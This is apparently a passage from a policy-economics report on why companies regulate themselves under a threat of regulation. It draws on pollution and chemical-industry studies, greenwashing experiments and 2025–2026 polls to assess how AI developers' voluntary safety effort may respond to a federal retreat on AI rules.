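The signal is informative only if a firm with high costs wouldn't send it. When compliance is expensive even for the better-placed firm, volunteering cuts its profit from 100 to 56, and the law later raises it to 127. It would give up 44 now to gain 27 later, which is worthwhile only if the later period counts at least 1.65 times as much as the earlier one. Above that threshold, the firm sometimes bluffs by volunteering, and the government may pass a law that does more harm than good.

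Denicolò gives two real cases. In 1992, California introduced gasoline standards that the industry association opposed and Arco, the largest firm, supported. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to consider it as the basis for the standards. The industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. In the second case, DuPont broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on the chemicals. Its patents on substitutes then gave it substantial market power. Both cases fit the model, but Denicolò chose them to illustrate it. Either company might have expected regulation anyway and wanted a version that suited it.

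The federal retreat should reduce this kind of effort too. Denicolò's firm volunteers because evidence could change the government's mind, but the administration of 2025 seems to have opposed AI safety rules regardless of their cost. The two theories differ on lobbying. A company engaged in preemptive self-regulation would prefer no law, while Denicolò's firm asks for one. Some AI developers have called for binding rules, but such calls are weak evidence for Denicolò's theory because they carry little risk when no rules are likely to pass. Support for a particular bill that would cost competitors more than the company backing it would be better evidence.

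In another version of the model, an established firm accepts higher costs because the rule makes it unprofitable for a newcomer to enter the market. This version doesn't fit California's framework requirement very well, because the requirement exempts smaller companies.

A developer may also want rules without wanting to hurt anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each company pays for its own safety work, and they share the revenue from the finished product, which is higher when the product is safer.

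Suppose each of two companies receives 4 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the units it adds. Without a law, each adds 2 units and earns 12. If either added a third, it would pay 5 more and receive only 4 more, because the other company gets half the benefit. A law that requires 3 units from the developer and 6 in the finished product raises each company's profit to 15. Each company gains because the law also binds the other, which is why Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device.

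A weaker law that applies only to the adapting company has the opposite effect. If the finished product must have 3.5 units of safety, the developer can add none and leave the adapting company to supply them all. The developer's profit rises from 12 to 14, and the product's safety falls from 4 units to 3.5. A developer might therefore do less if it expects regulation that would apply to its customers. The model assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which is more plausible for everyday reliability than for precautions against catastrophe, which buyers can hardly judge.

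### Safety work already paid for

Safety effort can continue after the threat that prompted it has passed. A company can't recover money already spent on safety by stopping, so only future costs matter when it decides whether to continue. If a testing system cost $20 million to build and costs $2 million a year to run, a developer that expects $3 million a year in benefits will keep it running, even though it wouldn't build the system today for the same benefits.

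American power companies, for example, had waged an "epic legal battle" against federal limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, according to E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*. By 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency was reconsidering its legal case for the rule, and the industry asked the agency to keep the rule in place. The Clean Energy Group (2018) and six other organisations, including two trade unions, wrote that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion to comply and that the controls were installed and operating.

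The companies were complying with a legal duty and asking to keep it, so the letter doesn't show that they would have run the controls without it. Unlike AI developers, they also had a financial reason to keep the rule. In many cases, state commissions were still deciding whether utilities could charge customers for the equipment, and the charges would presumably have been harder to justify if the federal government had dropped the rule.

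A company may also have the equipment and not use it properly. Wittenberg (2025), in *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, reports research finding that soot emissions from power plants rose nearly 20 percent above average during the government shutdown of 2018–19, when enforcement stalled.

For AI developers, sunk investment should matter most for security systems and automated tests, which cost much less to run than to build. It should matter less for red-teaming by outside experts, because the company has to pay them again for every model. The effect also weakens as models improve, since tests designed for one generation may be too easy for the next.

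### Waiting for the threat to return

A company may also keep up its safety effort when the threat of regulation recedes because it expects the threat to return. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* analyses a similar choice for firms that have built up advertising and dealerships in a market. This investment quickly becomes worthless if a firm stops using it, so firms tolerate losses for a while to avoid paying for it again when conditions improve. A safety team is similarly perishable, because its members find other jobs and their knowledge of the company's models goes out of date.

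Suppose a team costs $10 million a year to run and $20 million to rebuild, and brings $4 million a year in other benefits while the threat is absent. Keeping the team during that time loses $6 million a year. A developer that is certain the threat will return in three years should keep the team, because a loss of $18 million is less than the cost of rebuilding. If the developer expects to wait four years, a full presidential term, it would lose $24 million and should disband the team. If it sees only an even chance of the threat returning, it should keep the team for a wait of one year but not two.

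A developer that has disbanded its safety team needs a stronger reason to rebuild it than it would have needed to keep it. If the threat of regulation falls and then rises by the same amount, safety effort may therefore end up lower than it started.

Companies' reports on conflict minerals, whose sale can finance armed groups in central Africa, are consistent with this reasoning. American rules require companies to investigate whether such minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed a short form without the fuller report (Mondaq, 2019). The next year's filings were much like earlier ones. Congress's audit office estimated that 56 percent of companies reported whether their minerals came from the region, compared with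 53 and 49 percent in the two previous years (GAO, 2019).

Companies were still expected to file the short form, so the number that filed is weak evidence. It is more informative that only two companies in GAO's sample said they had relied on the 2017 statement to skip the fuller report or its audit, according to Cooley PubCo (2019), a law firm's blog. This may be because the staff could have changed their minds later and most companies already had a reporting process, but campaigners may have mattered too. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) shows that lawsuits and activists can discipline a firm even when the government can't enforce its own standard.

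The power plants in the shutdown behaved differently, even though nobody expected enforcement to stop for good. One likely reason is that a plant can pollute more for a few weeks and then return to normal at little cost, while a company that dismantles a reporting system has to rebuild it.

### One product, several governments

A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to consider every government that might regulate it. Suppose the likely federal rules would require 10 units of safety work, the European Union's 8 and California's 5. The developer does 10. If the federal threat disappears, it does 8. If the European rules had been the strictest, losing the federal threat would not change how much safety work the developer does.

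This depends on whether a company can profitably offer a less careful version elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products worldwide, because the European market was too large to abandon and separate versions would often be expensive. A developer might have to change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. Their conclusion was tentative, but firmer for uses the proposal classed as high-risk, such as medical devices, than for general-purpose models, which weren't in that class.

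Some safety practices are easier to confine to one region than others. A developer that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge before its European release has the results for every other market. Protecting the model's weights in Europe is of little use if someone can steal a copy in California. But a company can easily show a notice only to European users, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought there was only a modest chance that companies would extend such notices elsewhere.

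A test that European law requires is still compliance effort, even though Americans also benefit from it.

### What each explanation predicts

Steady safety effort in 2025 would be weak evidence about its cause, because sunk investment, an expected return of the threat and pressure from other governments would all produce it. The practices developers keep could distinguish these explanations. If sunk investment is the cause, developers should keep practices that are cheap to continue. If they expect the threat to return, they should also pay to keep practices that are expensive to rebuild. If the cause is pressure from other governments, they should keep whatever those governments might require, even if it is expensive to run and easy to restart.

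The predictions for 2026 assume that developers took Trump's June order as a sign that the federal threat had returned, but some may not have.

| Explanation | 2025, when the federal threat fell | 2026, if developers saw it return | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Voluntary effort falls, starting with the most expensive practices | Effort rises again | Developers keep expensive practices that only federal rules were likely to require, and have no other reason to |
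| Free-riding | Total effort holds steady or collapses, and more developers may take part before a collapse | Just enough developers resume the work, or none does | Developers keep paying for work that others would have done without them |
| Signalling | High-cost developers cut back, and low-cost developers can do more | High-cost developers do more, and low-cost developers hold back | Low-cost developers cut the most in 2025 and add the most in 2026 |
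| Raising rivals' costs | Low-cost developers volunteer less to influence federal policy, and may turn to the states | They volunteer more and lobby for rules that would cost competitors more | The developers that volunteer most oppose binding rules, or their competitors could comply just as cheaply |
| Sunk investment | Developers keep using existing tools but build few new ones | Little changes until the threat justifies new investment | Developers abandon working tools that cost little to run |
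| Temporary retreat | Developers keep teams that would be expensive to rebuild | Effort continues or grows without a rebuilding period | Developers disband such teams while expecting the threat to return soon |
| Several regulators | Developers drop only what no other government is likely to require | Effort changes only if federal rules would go further than the others | Developers drop practices that California or the EU might require, or release less carefully tested models in the United States |

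## Statistical evidence from older industries

Most statistical tests of the theory concern pollution, largely because American factories have to report it. Since 1987, manufacturing plants that handle large quantities of listed toxic chemicals have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each they release, and the agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Many of the recorded cuts went further than the law required. Researchers can use the data to follow thousands of plants for years and test whether those under a greater threat of regulation cut more.

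### Conservation groups as a measure of threat

Maxwell and colleagues compared American states and found lower toxic releases where more people belonged to conservation groups. Membership can serve as a measure of the threat of regulation because existing members have already done part of the work of organising to push for it. But the comparison used statewide totals, which can fall because one dirty factory closes and can't show which companies responded.

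*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. It compared their releases of certain chemicals with membership of the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, in the states where each company had plants. With other differences held constant, 10 percent more members per resident was associated with roughly 3 percent lower releases. The estimate is imprecise. If membership had no effect, chance would produce an association at least that strong between 6 and 10 percent of the time.

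Sierra Club membership is also an imprecise measure of the threat of new law, because members may complain to the plant manager, sue, or work at the plant themselves. Innes and Sam found that plants in states with more members faced more enforcement actions under existing law, so companies may have made some of the extra cuts to comply with that law. They found that companies selling directly to consumers cut no more than others, which suggests that pressure from green shoppers doesn't explain the result.

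### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The targets of this programme, known as 33/50, were unenforceable. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies, and the 1,294 that accepted had produced almost 59 percent of the releases in 1990.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies. They measured the threat of regulation by what a company might save in legal liabilities and the costs of complying with mandatory rules. They found that both these savings and public recognition gave companies a strong incentive to join the programme, and estimated that it reduced releases by less than 19 percent.

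Innes and Sam, who covered manufacturing more broadly, measured the threat by how closely regulators were already watching each company. About half the companies in the sample joined, and those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Companies were also more likely to join if they had been inspected more often or were involved in more of the toxic waste sites that the government was making companies clean up.

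The raw figures for their sample show what happened afterwards.

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a company's releases, 1991 to 1995 | −50% | −34% |
| Plants inspected in an average year, 1989–91 | 32% | 25% |
| Plants inspected in an average year, 1992–95 | 30% | 28% |
| Plants facing enforcement action in an average year, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Plants facing enforcement action in an average year, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

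Companies that join a programme like this may have been planning to clean up anyway. Innes and Sam corrected for that statistically and still estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. They also estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced a plant's inspections by 37 percent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. The EPA had told companies in writing that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but the companies seem to have expected some and received it.

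So the threat that moved companies here was mostly closer enforcement of existing laws. Companies under heavy scrutiny had more to gain from volunteering than those regulators had left alone, because it could win them some relief. This supports the idea that firms volunteer to get easier treatment from the government. It gives weaker support to the idea that they volunteer to stop a law from passing, although higher Sierra Club membership also made joining more likely.

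In the simpler of Innes and Sam's two full models, companies become more likely to join as membership rises to about one and a half times the sample average, and less likely after that. The basic model predicts this rise and fall, but a few unusual states could also produce it.

Studies disagree about whether the programme cut pollution at all. Releases were falling almost everywhere in these years, and Innes and Sam report that Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that the programme's effect disappeared once they allowed for the general trend. Innes and Sam also allowed for the trend and still found a large effect, but estimated that between 70 and 85 percent of it came in 1992, the first full year. That could mean that companies made the cheap cuts first. It could also mean that companies joined when they already had a cut under way, and that the statistical correction missed some of this. *Reassessment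 of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) falls between the two positions. It finds faster cuts among participants, but a weaker effect when the analysis uses data on which firms took part.

All these estimates compare companies that joined with companies that didn't, which is a poor way to measure the effect of a threat that both groups face. If fear of a new law made every company cut its releases by 20 percent, and joining added another 10 percentage points, the comparison would show only the 10. The aggregate figures may reflect such a shared effect. Between 1990 and 1996, non-participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 43 percent, while total releases of other reported chemicals fell by only 25 percent. Part of the gap arose because two of the 17 damaged the ozone layer and an international treaty was already phasing them out.

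### Promises under inspection

A company can also volunteer information. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies that find and report their own violations of environmental law receive lighter penalties. Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied who used the policy and found that plants were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been through some form of enforcement.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined whether industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a bad compliance record, which had the most to fix, were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation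 can't replace traditional enforcement.

This complicates the core prediction, because a stronger threat may produce more promises but lower the share that companies keep, by drawing in companies that only want the threat to go away. When the threat recedes, companies should make fewer new promises but may be more likely to keep them. Whether companies act on their promises seems to depend more on continued observation than on the original threat.

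In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves, which resembles what Innes and Sam found for 33/50. The self-reporting companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment looks justified.

One weakness of these studies as evidence about AI is that a plant auditing itself under the Clean Air Act is looking for breaches of binding law. The audit is voluntary, but it leads mostly to compliance effort. The plants also weren't randomly assigned to heavy or light inspection. Regulators may watch most closely the plants that would have improved anyway, perhaps because they are large and have staff for this work.

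### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the best-known case of an industry regulating itself after a disaster. The American chemical industry's trade association set it up in 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Members had to adopt six codes of practice, covering areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but in the program's first decade the association didn't punish members that ignored them.

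Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 paper, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity and scored the plant by how far the total was above or below their estimate for a typical plant of its size and type. Then they compared members' progress with that of non-members.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. They had also started out dirtier than similar companies, which makes the result worse for the programme, because a company with a lot of pollution usually has cheap ways to cut it. Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but the speed-up was among non-members.

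The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference between members and others was no longer statistically significant. That method uses only data from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these, since membership went from 130 to 160 companies. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. A 2013 study cited in *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) also found no reduction in pollution from membership.

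Free-riding is the best explanation for the result. The public couldn't easily tell one chemical company from another, so a member that did nothing still benefited somewhat from the programme's good name. King and Lenox contrasted this with American nuclear power, where operators set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident. By most accounts the institute worked well. It had far fewer members than the chemical programme, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish operators that ignored the institute.

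When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the findings, the industry responded that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been cleaning up over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often on third parties to check them.

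The study shows that joining a programme that exists to improve an industry's reputation is very poor evidence of effort. Counting members would have suggested that voluntary effort grew by almost a quarter between 1990 and 1996. But the study can't rule out that the threat of regulation affected chemical companies, because non-members faced the same threat and were cleaning up too.

### When the pressure lifted

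All the studies so far examine what happens when the threat of regulation is present or growing. There is much less evidence about what happens when it shrinks, as it did with the federal retreat on AI.

When the 33/50 programme closed in 1995, participants lost the official recognition and the annual attention to their targets. Hoang and his co-authors followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. They estimate that participation reduced releases of the target chemicals by as much as 66 percent while the programme ran and by a further 20 to 30 percent after it ended. Participants also cut their releases of chemicals the programme had never covered, by up to 27 percent while it ran and by up to 60 percent afterwards.

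Their explanation is that companies had changed how they worked. To meet the targets, participants adopted more of what the EPA calls source reduction, such as redesigning a process to create less waste. After 1995 they still adopted more of these measures than other companies, but the difference shrank over time. Other researchers found that participants filed fewer environmental patents after the programme ended. So the existing improvements lasted, but companies seem to have searched less for new ones, roughly as the sunk-investment explanation predicts.

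But the EPA ended a programme it regarded as a success. It kept its power to regulate the chemicals, and plants still had to publish their releases every year, so the threat of regulation may hardly have fallen. Over 18 years, other things could also have made the companies that joined differ from those that didn't. The estimates are much better evidence that voluntary effort can outlast the programme that started it than that it can survive a government hostile to regulation.

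American climate policy provides a closer parallel. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, and the Senate abandoned the effort in July 2010. The Chicago Climate Exchange, whose members had volunteered to cut their emissions or buy permits from each other, stopped trading permits at the end of that year, after the price had fallen from several dollars a ton to a few cents. The timing suggests that voluntary effort fell along with the threat of regulation, but this is only one case, and the members' commitments were due to run out in 2010 anyway. Members that left the exchange might also have kept their emissions down, or never have cut them much.

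Companies' own climate reports from the period are inconclusive. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research by Kim and Lyon showing that companies were selective about the greenhouse gas cuts they voluntarily reported to the government, and that the cuts may have been only greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna therefore used the compulsory toxics data instead.

The evidence on how investors reacted to the next reversal is better. Donald Trump's victory in November 2016 surprised investors (one betting exchange had given Hillary Clinton an 83 percent chance), and a month later Trump chose Scott Pruitt, a climate sceptic, to run the EPA. *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) examines how the shares of large and medium-sized American companies responded to both events. It scores each company on carbon intensity, which is its current emissions divided by its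 market value, and on climate responsibility, which is a rating of its plans and voluntary measures, such as targets for future cuts. The two scores were only weakly related.

Shares in carbon-intensive companies rose, as one would expect when the threat of regulation falls, but so did shares in climate-responsible companies. The second rise is odd if investors saw voluntary climate measures as a way to prevent regulation, because those measures had just become less useful.

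Ramelli and colleagues suggest that investors expected a "boomerang", in which Trump's rollback would eventually lead to stricter policy than if it had never happened. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since investors rewarded responsibility mainly in companies with long-term shareholders and carbon intensity mainly in companies with short-term shareholders. Financial analysts also raised their near-term profit forecasts for the carbon-intensive companies but left those for the responsible ones unchanged through the four years of Trump's term, so investors who rewarded responsibility were paying for something they expected later.

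The 2020 election provided a second test. Trump did better than expected on election night, and climate-responsible shares fell behind for three days while the result was uncertain. They rose strongly once the networks called the election for Joe Biden. The prospect of a Trump victory was therefore bad for these shares in 2020, although his actual victory in 2016 had been good for them. The boomerang explanation can account for this, since a second term would have delayed the return of strict policy. But that explanation can be made to fit opposite results, and some investors may simply have started to like such companies more.

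The study measured share prices, so it doesn't show whether any company changed its conduct after the election. But a manager who saw investors reward climate plans just as the government turned against climate policy had a reason to keep those plans, and that reason came from the expectation of future regulation. This is the temporary-retreat explanation applied to investors, who expected regulation to return.

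In these cases, companies kept up their efforts where they had built them into production, and extended them to things nobody had asked for. Efforts that depended on new inventions weakened. The Chicago exchange, the only voluntary scheme that clearly collapsed, had given its members permits whose value depended heavily on future government action.

### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI safety, which has no agreed unit of measurement. Some of the pollution cuts also saved money by reducing wasted material, and few tests for dangerous capabilities seem likely to pay for themselves that way.

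The small number of companies is an even greater obstacle. Innes and Sam had data on 1,257 plants, enough to separate the effects of a company's size, inspections, industry and state. Suppose there were only six frontier developers and three of them faced a stronger threat. Even if those three all did more safety work than the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 20. If one of them fell slightly behind one of the others, the result would be unremarkable. A regression on frontier AI companies is therefore close to useless, and the evidence has to come from the details of what each company did and when.

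Some of the qualitative findings should carry over better. Membership in Responsible Care was a bad measure of effort, and the number of companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges is probably no better. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that a small group of companies can regulate itself if someone is ready to punish members that don't make an effort. Frontier AI has a similarly small group, but after January 2025 the federal government no longer wanted to take on that enforcement role.

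The 33/50 results also suggest looking at existing law as well as proposed law. Companies volunteered most when regulators were already scrutinizing them, and few regulators have scrutinized American AI developers. If AI companies behave similarly, the Action Plan's short passage on reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations may have weakened their motive to volunteer more than its length suggests. An open investigation is a much more immediate problem for a company than a bill that might never pass.

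King and Lenox could identify free riders in the chemical industry only because the law already required every plant, whether or not it belonged to the programme, to report the same chemicals in the same units. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and how to describe the results. If a developer halved its testing after a change of government, its published safety report could still be as long as before.

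## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens demand for regulation

The pollution studies measured what companies did under pressure, but not whether their critics wanted less regulation afterwards. Preemptive self-regulation is worthwhile for companies only if it reduces that demand. Researchers can test this more directly in experiments, by describing a voluntary programme to people and measuring whether their support for a law falls.

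In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action weakens demand for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Voters choose the legislators, activists bear much of the burden of organising, and officials write and enforce the rules. Audubon, a bird conservation group, helped the researchers study activists, and the survey of officials was a pilot for a permanent panel called CivicPulse.

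Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure in a summary for Stanford's business school. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary step the industry might take and asked again. In the packaging example, companies promised containers with either 70 percent recycled content (a "deep" programme) or 30 percent (a "shallow" one), and either all the companies or only half took part.

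Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In simulations of the possible political effects, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when there was no voluntary programme. A programme that the whole industry joined cut this to 4 percent if it was deep and 16 percent if it was shallow. Without broad participation, even a deep programme lowered the figure only slightly.

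If everyone joined, the shallow programme had an effect of 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for the deep one. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing (exaggerating how much good a company does for the environment) may be effective. The suggested reason is that a programme covering every company, as a law would, looks like a real substitute for one.

This changes the argument about free-riding. In the earlier example of three AI developers, based on Dawson and Segerson's model, one developer could leave the work to the other two because only the total mattered. But if critics look at who has joined, a single holdout might be enough to bring regulation on everyone. In that case, a developer that left would save 16 but face a law costing it 50, so it would stay. But the experiments tested only participation by half the industry and by all of it, so they don't show whether nine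 companies in ten would be enough.

The result also suggests that an industry should prefer a pledge lenient enough for its least willing member to sign. The 2023 White House pledges look rather like this, since fifteen companies had signed much the same general promises by September. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the government helped draw up the list and wanted broad participation for its own reasons.

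### What the answers can and cannot prove

The researchers decided what people read, so they could attribute a change in stated support to the programme they had described. This avoids the main problem with the pollution data, where companies under a greater threat also differed in other ways. But people who answer the same question twice, with new information in between, may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. This affects comparisons between programmes less, because everyone answered twice. The finding that participation matters more than strictness is therefore probably more reliable than the size of the overall drop in support.

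The simulated percentages warrant more caution because they are predictions of political victories based on survey answers. A real bill's success also depends on lobbying, the legislative timetable and other news.

The experiments don't show why companies volunteer, because they studied the audience and not the company. Malhotra says that JUUL, which makes nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to prevent a wider ban. That may well be right, but the experiments show only that preemption could work if a company tried it. A company might also volunteer for other reasons and get the political benefit by accident.

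It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. People gave their second answer soon after reading about the programme, and no accident happened in between. A company trying to prevent a law needs its critics to stay satisfied for years, including after an accident.

### When critics answer back

When companies describe their voluntary efforts, someone usually contradicts them. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how such criticism affects public demand for regulation. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults read one of three texts. One neutrally described a parliamentary procedure. Another described what retailers were doing voluntarily about plastic waste, or what car importers were doing about emissions. The third gave the same description, followed by a mock magazine article that accused the companies of exaggerating. The retailers' main promise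 was to remove at least 12,000 tonnes of plastic packaging by the end of 2020, almost 5 percent of Swiss household plastic waste.

The accusation damaged the companies' image but barely changed support for laws. On a seven-point scale, belief that the voluntary measures worked was 0.68 points lower among people who had read the accusation than among those who had read the neutral text. People who had read the accusation were only 0.16 points more in favour of compulsory reporting than those who had read the companies' claims alone, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in their support for cutting the products' use by law.

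The effects differed by political leaning. People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation didn't raise their support above that of people who had read the neutral text. On the right, the claims didn't lower average support, and the accusation tended to raise it. A voluntary programme may therefore weaken support for regulation most among the people who would otherwise campaign for it.

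For AI, this suggests that exposing a broken safety pledge could hurt a developer's reputation without reviving much demand for a law. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a better check on companies than shifts in public opinion, which fits the economic model's emphasis on the cost of organising. But many of the Swiss respondents already supported restricting disposable products, so their support may have had little room to rise.

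Other experiments have found effects in both directions. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) supports Malhotra and colleagues' finding, as its title indicates. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies on practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, which found that a corporate announcement can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. The announcement may increase support by alerting people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

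The studies may disagree partly because they asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' new practice compulsory, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter rules, such as banning a product that companies had offered to improve. Both results could hold, since a pledge might weaken demand for a drastic law while showing that a milder one is practical. If AI pledges work this way, they would reduce support for licensing frontier models but increase support for compulsory safety frameworks. California's legislators cited companies' existing frameworks when they made such frameworks compulsory, but a single case can't show that the voluntary practice led to the law.

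### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' safety pledges changes support for AI laws. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about the pledges, then ask everyone whether they support compulsory AI testing. If 65 percent of people normally support it, about 1,500 people in each half would usually be enough to detect a drop of five percentage points. A better version would also vary how many developers participants are told have signed, and would question the same people again months later.

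The closest work is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the study could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

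Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large. Americans preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred company control, and the pooled sample had no clear preference about who should control AI in the workplace.

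This leaves some room for preemption, since many people seem to care more about whether rules protect them than about who writes them. A company programme might satisfy them if it convinced them that safety came first. But the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, where the risks differ from those that safety frameworks address. Participants also had no reason to doubt that the companies in the hypothetical proposals would keep their word.

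Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support AI regulation as people who didn't, once other differences were held constant. People who saw AI as very risky were more likely to support it. If perceived risk causes that support, a pledge would have to make AI seem less dangerous to reduce it, and improving the company's image wouldn't be enough. That may be hard for a frontier developer, because when it announces tests for whether a model can help build biological weapons, people learn that the company thinks the model might be able to.

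### Demand for AI regulation despite the pledges

When the White House announced the first pledges in 2023, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported that most Americans supported them in principle but many didn't trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. People can evidently approve of a pledge and still want something stronger.

By June 2026, most people wanted something stronger than voluntary action. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between compulsory and voluntary approaches. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should settle disputes over safety.

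| Question | Government or compulsory | Companies or voluntary | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Should government or companies lead on safety standards? (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Who should have the final say when they disagree about safety? (Verasight) | 49% | 16% | 35% |

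These margins are much wider than the gap between government and company control in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, partly because the methods differ. People answering a poll only about who should be in charge have to choose on that basis, while participants in the experiment could weigh who was in charge against other things they cared about more. The AI Policy Institute also used an online panel of volunteers, and only half of its respondents aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

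In the Verasight poll, 89 percent supported making companies publish their safety test results, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. People were suspicious of rules proposed by the industry, with 43 percent thinking the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies and only 9 percent thinking they were mainly meant to protect the public. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines.

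Demand for regulation also seems to have grown. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Among Republicans, 61 percent wanted more. Developers made new voluntary commitments during 2026, but these didn't reverse the trend. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

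The polls can't show whether the pledges weakened demand for regulation, because they can't show what people would have wanted without the pledges. Many people may never have heard of them. If hearing about the pledges cut support for a law by ten points, and one person in ten had heard, national support would fall by one point, which is well within the AI Policy Institute's 4.2-point margin of error. More alarming news about AI could also have raised demand by more than the pledges lowered it.

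In the same poll, support for drastic measures seemed to depend on the alternative. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but support for the ban fell to 21 percent when the alternative was compulsory safety standards. People who seem to want a ban will often settle for less, as the packaging experiments also found. The pollsters didn't offer voluntary pledges as the alternative to a ban, so it isn't known whether people would settle for those.

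A developer could also prevent a law without persuading most voters, by satisfying a few legislators and advocacy groups, because organising for a law takes far more effort than answering a poll. Malhotra and colleagues found that activists and officials responded to voluntary programmes too, but nobody seems to have repeated that part of their work for AI.

The polls do help to explain the federal retreat. In December 2025, almost a year into the retreat, 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. The threat of regulation had fallen because the government was less willing to act, not because the public had stopped wanting it. Developers that cut their voluntary effort in 2025 could not have done so because the public was satisfied.

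## Audits and scorecards of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

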